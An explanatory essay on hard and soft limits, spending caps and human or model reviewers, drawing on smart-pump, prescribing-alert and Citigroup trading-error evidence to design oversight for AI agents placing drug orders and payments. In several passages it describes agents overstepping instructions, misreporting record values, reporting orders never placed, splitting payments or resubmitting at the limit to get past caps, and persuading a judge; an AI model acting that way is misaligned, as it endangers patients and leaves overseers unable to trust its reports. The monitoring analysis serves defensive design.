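Testing whether an alert appears does not show what a nurse would do next. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) analysed three years of pump logs from a neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati, with over 370,000 infusion starts. Hard limits blocked 160 attempts to set too high a dose, up to 29 times the maximum. The researchers examined 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing faster.

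Nurses overrode 8,075 (79%) of the 10,168 warnings about doses above a soft limit, and cancelled or reprogrammed the other 2,093 infusions. Many of the doses were only 20% to 50% above the soft limit and far below the hard one, so an override was not necessarily a mistake. The warnings also came in clusters, and in one month a single baby accounted for three quarters of them. A nurse looking after that baby would have had little reason to read the next warning carefully.

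Dose limits work only if the nurse selects the drug from the pump's library. In Cincinnati, nurses ran 13% of infusions in the pump's basic mode, which has no dose limits. They did so partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they used. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% of infusions at a hospital in Bogotá ran in basic mode during its first year with a new monitoring system.

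The Bogotá pumps also recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks over 35,738 infusions. Someone tried to give the sedative midazolam at 200 mg an hour, when the maximum was 15. Attempts to give norepinephrine ranged from 0.9 to 280 mcg/kg/min, against a maximum of 0.8. An entry 350 times the maximum is almost certainly an error, but a nurse might choose 0.9 deliberately for a patient in shock, so the blocks can't all be counted as prevented overdoses.

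Neither hospital had a comparison group, so we can't tell from the logs whether fewer patients came to harm, and an older audit gives reason to doubt it. Husch and colleagues checked infusions across a hospital that used ordinary pumps and found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. Range checks can miss a rate that is wrong for the patient but normal for the drug. According to *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, Husch and colleagues estimated that smart pumps working on their own would have prevented only one of the errors they found.

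The two kinds of result are consistent because hard limits stop rare, enormous errors, while most wrong rates are smaller and fall within the limits. The pump can catch these smaller errors only by comparing the rate with the order. Kuitunen and colleagues favour connecting pumps to the health record, so that the order fills in the rate and the nurse only confirms it. This would remove the retyping that causes many pump errors, but it would also send an agent's wrong order straight to the pump.

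### Warnings at the ordering screen

Doctors override most prescribing alerts too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) cites override rates from 49% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020.

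Many of the warnings should be overridden because they are not clinically relevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The review was limited to 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher across all drugs.

Dose warnings may be among the alerts that people handle worst. At another Saudi hospital, 41% of 11,350 overridden high-priority alerts concerned doses. Doctors and pharmacists were less likely to respond appropriately to dose alerts than to others, according to *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*. The alert that Lucca dismissed in the Septra case was a dose warning.

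Warnings that are often overridden can still be useful, because the few that people heed may prevent serious errors. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. The effect of dose-range checks could be isolated in seven of them, and six of those found better prescribing. But most of the 69 studies didn't meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and those with weaker designs were more likely to report a benefit. Of the 13 randomized trials, 8 found that alerts improved prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies.

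#### A near-hard stop that worked too well

If people ignore warnings, a hospital could make the warnings harder to override. Strom and colleagues (2010) tried this in a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The alert appeared when a doctor ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. One group got a nearly hard stop, which doctors could usually get past only by calling the pharmacy, and the other got the hospitals' standard procedure.

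The researchers counted an alert as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 111 of 194 alerts with the near-hard stop succeeded (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 without it (13.5%). But four patients in the near-hard stop group who needed warfarin or the antibiotic got it late, and the university's review board ended the trial after six months. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed.

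Success meant that the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. A doctor who gave up on a drug that the patient needed also met that standard, so some of the delays may have counted as successes. A hospital that measures a hard limit only by how many orders it stops could make the same mistake.

The trial tested a stop on orders for a drug combination that is sometimes the right treatment. A limit of 1,000 mcg on levothyroxine would block far fewer correct orders. The danger of delaying treatment grows as a hospital moves a hard limit closer to doses that some patients need.

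### The Citigroup error

Banks use the same two kinds of limit on trades. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the morning.

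The trader made a unit error. The order screen had one field for the value of the trade in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order was nearly 7,700 times too large.

The trader did check the total. But the feed that supplied the index price was down, and the software used a price of −1 instead. It multiplied this by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

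A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of them were hard blocks, mixed in with the soft warnings. One soft limit of $100 million applied to the whole order, but because of the missing price, its warning said only that the software could not find the total. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A last box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

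By then, hard blocks had removed $248 billion of the order, and later controls blocked or suspended most of the rest. A trading program also limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day. Still, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. An index of European shares fell by about 4%, and the firm lost $48 million.

The hard limits failed because the main one applied separately to each of the order's 349 share sales and was set at $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average intended sale of about $166,000. Even after the error, the average sale was $1.27 billion, still below that limit. The hard blocks stopped only 58 of the 349 sales.

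According to the FCA, two other limits would have stopped the whole order. One was a hard limit on an order's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013. Eleven days after the error, London added one of $4 billion. The other limit blocked any sale larger than 95% of the number of shares normally traded in a day. Citigroup already applied it to orders that took a different route to the market. Like a dose limit per kilogram, this limit scales with the case, so it can be tight for a small company and loose for a large one.

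The $4 billion limit is still high. If a trader enters $580 million instead of $58 million, the order will trigger only the soft limit, so the new hard limit does more to protect the market from a catastrophe than to protect the bank from a typical tenfold error.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to apply automatic limits to orders before they reach an exchange. The limits must reject orders that are too large, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of the limits, so a client's trading program cannot raise its own limit.

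### Setting limits for an agent

None of these studies or cases involved an AI agent. Hard limits should still work well for agents, provided that the hospital's or bank's server enforces them and the agent cannot change them. The market access rule similarly prevents clients from controlling the limits.

Soft limits carry over badly from human users to AI agents. If the tool replies that a dose is high and asks for a reason, a language model can always write a plausible one. Each model would have to be tested to see whether it also reconsiders the dose. It is safer for the soft limit to hold the agent's order until a person has looked at it.

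Whether staff can keep up with warnings depends on where the limit is set. The Cincinnati unit had about nine warnings a day for doses above a soft limit, few enough for a pharmacist to review. The hospital whose alerts proved mostly irrelevant had about 117 alerts of all kinds a day, and reviewers would soon approve them without reading them.

An agent may also change its order just to fit the limit. If the server rejects 1,000 mcg and replies that the maximum is 300 mcg, the agent might resubmit the order at 300 mcg, which is still three times what Keller needs. The reply should tell the agent to recheck the weight and the doctor's request. The server can also hold the next order for the same drug and patient, even if the new dose is within the limits.

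Nurses could avoid the limits by using the pump's basic mode, and an agent's tools should not offer a similar way around them. If a drug is missing from the library, the server should refuse the agent's order and pass it to a pharmacist. If the server lacks a weight or price it needs for a check, it should also refuse the order and pass it to a person. Citigroup's software carried on without a price.

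#### Caps on the total

A limit on each action does not cap the total across many actions. An agent allowed to send up to $500 per payment can lose $100,000 in an hour by making 200 payments, all within the limit.

Hospitals set similar limits on pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* lists the settings, which include the size of each dose, a lockout interval between doses and an hourly maximum. For example, with 1 mg doses and a six-minute lockout, a patient could get 10 mg an hour. An hourly maximum of 6 mg would stop the pump after six doses.

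For an agent's payments, the server would accept an amount a only if

a ≤ c and a + S ≤ C

where c is the cap on one payment, S is what the agent has already sent in the past day, and C is the daily cap. With a daily cap of $2,000, the agent in the example could lose $2,000 instead of $100,000. All copies of an agent that draw on the same account should share one total, since they may all make the same error at once. Drug orders need a total as well, because two orders for paracetamol can each be within the limit and together come to twice the daily maximum.

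A cap on the total also covers transactions that are split to stay under a per-transaction limit. In 2018, an exchange rejected a Citigroup order for 3,516,027 shares because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order. Staff split it into two smaller orders, according to the PRA. This was not improper, but only the first part reached the exchange before the auction closed, and the matching sale did not get through either. Citigroup lost $2.7 million. An agent whose payment is too large might well split it in the same way to finish its task. Besides capping the total, the server could treat several payments to one recipient as a single payment.

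The cap should be in money rather than in coins or shares. A $1,000 limit on market value would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, whereas a limit on the number of coins would have needed constant adjustment. A single range is not useful for ordinary payments because they vary too much, and a company may pay both $20 and $50,000 invoices. Comparing each payment with earlier ones to the same supplier narrows the expected range, just as a child's weight narrows the range of suitable doses.

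#### A way past the limit

A limit that stops every tenfold error will sometimes stop a correct order. At the Helsinki unit, a hard limit for dopamine has to be below 20 mcg/kg/min to block all tenfold overdoses of the usual doses, and the highest dose the unit normally uses is 15 mcg/kg/min. For norepinephrine, the hard limit has to be below 1 mcg/kg/min, and a few very sick babies may need more than any fixed limit allows.

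Those patients need a person who can authorize the dose quickly. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* notes that a hard stop may let a clinician continue after a required step, such as consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. In Philadelphia, that step was a phone call to the pharmacy, and four patients still got their drugs late. With an agent, the doctor may also believe the order has been placed while it is still in a queue. The server should notify the doctor at once that the order is waiting, and pass the request to someone else if nobody answers within a few minutes.

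The agent can prepare the request for an exception by listing the dose, the limit it exceeds, the patient's weight and the source of each number. But only a person should be able to grant the exception, through a login the agent cannot use. This does not ensure that the person examines the request carefully.

An exception should cover one order for one patient and then expire. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices jump, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error in May 2022. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken sales.

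## Double checks by people and by other models

When an agent's order exceeds a limit, a person has to decide whether to let it through. Hospitals already have a second nurse check doses of risky drugs before the first nurse gives them. A doctor, a pharmacist or a second model could check an agent's orders in the same way.

### What a second nurse adds

In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, for example by asking whether 2.1 mL is right. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* recommends independent checks because people tend to find the answer they have been led to expect.

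Nurses rarely check independently, even where the rules require it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these independently (1.0%) and did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). The other 231 got an incomplete check or none.

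A reviewer looked for errors without knowing which doses the nurses had checked. Where policy required a double check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to contain an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The interval is wide because few doses went unchecked, and the checks may still have reduced the odds of an error by as much as a third. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to show how well independent checks work.

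When policy made double checks optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses who request an optional check may do so because they want to know whether the dose is right. But careful nurses may also request more checks and make fewer errors anyway, so the checks may not explain the difference. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

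The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. It concluded that there is too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors or harm. ISMP replied that all seven studies that had tested for an effect found fewer errors with a double check, and it still recommends independent checks for a small number of especially dangerous tasks. Of the three good-quality studies, the review counts one as favourable to double checks, while ISMP counts two.

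In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), nurses treated a simulated patient with sepsis. According to ECRI, adding a second nurse raised the detection rate from 54% to 100% for a wrong vial, but only from 9% to 33% for a wrong weight-based dose. In some cases, a more experienced second nurse talked the first out of acting on a correct suspicion.

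Telling the second nurse exactly what to look for helps. In another study that ECRI lists, second nurses noticed 15% of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that included instructions to verify the patient's identifiers.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor checks to interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. Each nurse may also rely on the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians, the median participant completed one of the seven steps of a double check.

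Some hospitals are dropping the requirement for double checks. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) report that one American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring them for most drugs, and that neither errors nor harm differed before and after the change. However, a single unit may have too few serious errors to reveal a small change.

### Why a primed check adds so little

Suppose two checks each miss a share m of errors. The share that gets past both is

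m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the checks are independent, ρ is 0. If the second misses exactly the errors that the first misses, ρ is 1.

With two checks that each miss 10%, independence gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both checks |
|---|---|
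| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

An independent second check removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, while one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first check's removes less than half. Priming the second checker with the first person's answer raises the correlation because it also passes on any mistake in that answer. Several nurses questioned Felicity's dalteparin dose but accepted the pharmacy's approval as the answer, so they missed the same error as the pharmacist.

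Misses can also correlate without any priming, as when two nurses separately calculate a dose from the same wrong weight.

### People who approve an agent's requests

Someone who approves an agent's request usually sees a finished action and a button, so their check is primed by seeing the agent's answer first. Most of the data on these approvals come from coding agents, because many of them ask for permission before running a command.

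According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when they look at something closely.

Anthropic paid for a study with 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people read approval requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

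A model that reviews each command blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People refused only six that the model had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a pharmacist with a real patient would probably be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with its automated check.

Attention also seems to fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code submitted by agents to open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, but that would not fully explain why the reviewers who became more lenient also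 commented less.

Asking people less often may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading recent bank transactions.

| How the agent got permission | Requests per person | Approval of the seven actions, when asked |
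|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model passed on only the doubtful actions | 10 | 46% |
| The person wrote rules in advance | 10.9 on average | 67% |

In the second group, seven of the ten requests deserved suspicion, but people were no stricter than those who had to approve everything. In the third group, people mostly wrote rules that told the agent to ask, then said yes when it did. Some of the approvals were reasonable, since one of the seven requests was to call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the third group later, without assigning them at random.

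A wrong dose in a valid order resembles the defects in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 programmers reviewed code from an agent. Some of the code was wrong but passed the automatic tests. Although the programmers had been warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

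Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence of whether participants had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others. A recent failure also seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

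### Models that check an agent's orders

A model doesn't get tired after 50 requests, but it may miss other errors. To test this, Ghafouri planted errors in runs on MedAgentBench, the simulated hospital record, and asked other models to find them.

Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The errors included another patient's record number, a dose multiplied or divided by ten, a changed unit and a valid code for the wrong drug or test. Six open-weight models acted as judges: Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma with medical training. Each judge examined the correct runs and the faulty copies separately.

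A judge that flags every run catches every error but is useless. Ghafouri therefore compared each faulty copy with its original, using a score called paired discrimination:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number where the judge flagged only the faulty copy, and b₀₁ is the number where it flagged only the original. Δ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags everything. If a judge flags 90 of 100 faulty copies and 20 of the 100 originals, Δ is 0.7.

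The score depended mostly on what the judges could see. These are averages for the six judges when their instructions told them to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged by the error | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record's replies as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
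| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that sees only the final answer can't detect an error that leaves the answer unchanged. The tool calls show what the agent ordered, and the replies from the patient's record show whether the order fits the patient. Without those replies, a judge can't know that a potassium reading of 3.4 was really 2.5.

Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help judges overall, and it reduced Δ by 0.18 when the agent had misreported a value from the record. The reasoning may prime a judge the way a colleague's answer primes a nurse. Some judges noticed an error and excused it. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe, and nine explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

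#### Rules and judges miss different errors

Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based checker, an ordinary program that tests whether, for example, the patient number matches the task and the dose follows the dosing rule. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each method caught, with the judges seeing everything:

| Planted error | Number | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
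|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Changed unit | 60 | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 100 | 78 | 85 |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Value from the record misreported | 60 | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
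| All errors | 416 | 71 | 84 | 87 |

The checker caught every tenfold dose but only 30% of the changed units and none of the wrong codes. It evidently had no rule that compared a code with what the task asked for. The judges made up for this gap, and the checker caught the ignored lab results and missing orders that the judges overlooked. Together, the checker and a majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. The table implies that the errors they both missed were all misreported values, because one method or the other caught every error of every other type.

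The average judge caught 49% of misreported values, but a majority vote of the judges caught only 35%, because voting discards a correct warning whenever most of the judges miss the error.

MedGemma, which a hospital might choose as its checker because of its medical training, was the only one of the six judges to miss any tenfold overdoses. It called four of the nine overdose runs safe, which is an especially dangerous error. The other five judges caught all nine, including Gemma 3, the general model of the same size.

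These results come from a single simulated record system with short tasks. Ghafouri planted each error and scripted nearly all the correct medication orders, so a real agent's errors may be harder to spot. The comparison also favored the checker, because its rules covered several of the same faults that Ghafouri planted. A run counted as correct only if the checker had passed it, so the checker could not raise a false alarm in this comparison. None of the judges was a frontier model, and stronger models may well miss fewer errors.

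### Models that share their errors

Ghafouri's six judges together reached a Δ of only about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone, which suggests that they tend to miss the same errors. If the judges failed independently, a hospital could add more of them until almost no errors got through.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap in models' errors on another task, choosing the better of two answers. Among ten judges built from five open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56, even though they came from three different companies and each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation of 0.5 in the calculation above is therefore realistic for strong models, at least on this task, but the overlap on clinical orders may be different.

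Hossain and colleagues express the loss as a number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three frontier models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

Choosing a second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, and so do more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

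The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07, but the open-weight models were wrong about a third of the time. At the average accuracies, a frontier model and an open-weight one would both be wrong on about 5% of the items, hardly better than two frontier models. They would also disagree on about 35%, compared with 11% for two frontier models, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.

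Asking one model the same question in different ways gives even less assurance that its answers are independent. Atta-Duncan's small test could not show that changing the number format worked better than rephrasing the question.

### When most warnings are false

As with other checks, even a good judge raises mostly false alarms when few orders are wrong. With p again the share of orders that are wrong, and s and f the shares of wrong and correct orders that the judge flags, the share of its warnings that are right is

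p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Gemma 3, one of the two best judges, flagged 85% of the faulty runs and 3% of the correct ones. Suppose a hospital uses it to check 10,000 orders, 1% of which are wrong. It flags 85 of the 100 wrong orders and 297 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about 22% of its warnings are right. (Ghafouri gives 25%, presumably from rates before rounding.)

| Share of orders that are wrong | Warnings per 10,000 orders | Warnings that are right |
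|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,350 | 90% |
| 5% | 710 | 60% |
| 1% | 382 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 308 | 3% |

In Ghafouri's experiment, the agents broke at least one of the checker's rules in 25% of their own runs. A judge tested on agents that break the rules this often would look far more useful than it would be with a good agent.

Nurses spent 6.4 minutes on a double check. At that rate, a person would need about 41 hours to review the 382 warnings. With 10,000 orders a day, that would be the work of five people.

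Reducing false alarms usually means missing more errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A quick first pass flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A second, slower look at the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. If 1% of actions were wrong, about 68% of the warnings from the full check would be right. These rates are for coding commands, so a hospital checking drug orders would have to measure its own.

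### Making the second check independent

Anthropic's check and Ghafouri's findings conflict on whether a judge should see the results of an agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes both the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving, and the tool results, where an attacker could hide instructions. Adding them back made the check worse at catching agents that overstepped. Ghafouri also found that the agent's explanations did not help, but that the record's replies were essential.

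The difference probably comes from the errors each was looking for. A judge can often detect from the command and the user's request that nobody asked the agent to delete a database, but it needs more information to determine whether a dose fits the patient's weight. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap with identifiers. If an agent acts on job abc123 and the user never named that job, Anthropic's check can't determine whether the agent looked up the identifier or invented it.

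A hospital can avoid much of this conflict by having ordinary software fetch the few facts a judge needs from the patient's record, such as weight, birth date and latest potassium level. The judge then gets these values without the agent's account of them or free text that could contain hidden instructions.

Ghafouri's judges all saw the agent's order or its answer, so their checks were still primed. For an independent check, a second model can receive the doctor's request and the patient's data, but not the agent's order, and write its own order. Software then compares the two orders field by field and holds the agent's order if they differ. If the agent orders 1,000 mcg of levothyroxine for Maria Keller, the fictional patient, and the second model orders 100 mcg, the software stops the error even if neither model detects it.

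Having a second model work out the order independently takes more computing than asking it whether the order looks right, and the two models can still agree on a wrong order. If a patient's weight of 138 pounds is recorded without a unit, both may read it as 138 kilograms. A calculator is a better check on the multiplication. The second model is more useful for interpreting the doctor's request, which may be ambiguous or buried in a long note.

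A person can also check independently. The screen can show the pharmacist the patient's details and the request, with an empty field for the dose, instead of showing the agent's dose beside an "Approve" button. This takes longer, so it suits only a few dangerous drugs, which is also where ISMP recommends independent checks.

The hospital can test its reviewers the way it tests its software checks, with deliberately wrong orders for a fictional patient. As in Anthropic's experiment, software inserts one among the real requests, records whether the reviewer stops it, and keeps it from reaching the pharmacy either way. If reviewers miss more of these orders late in a shift, they need shorter shifts or fewer orders to review.
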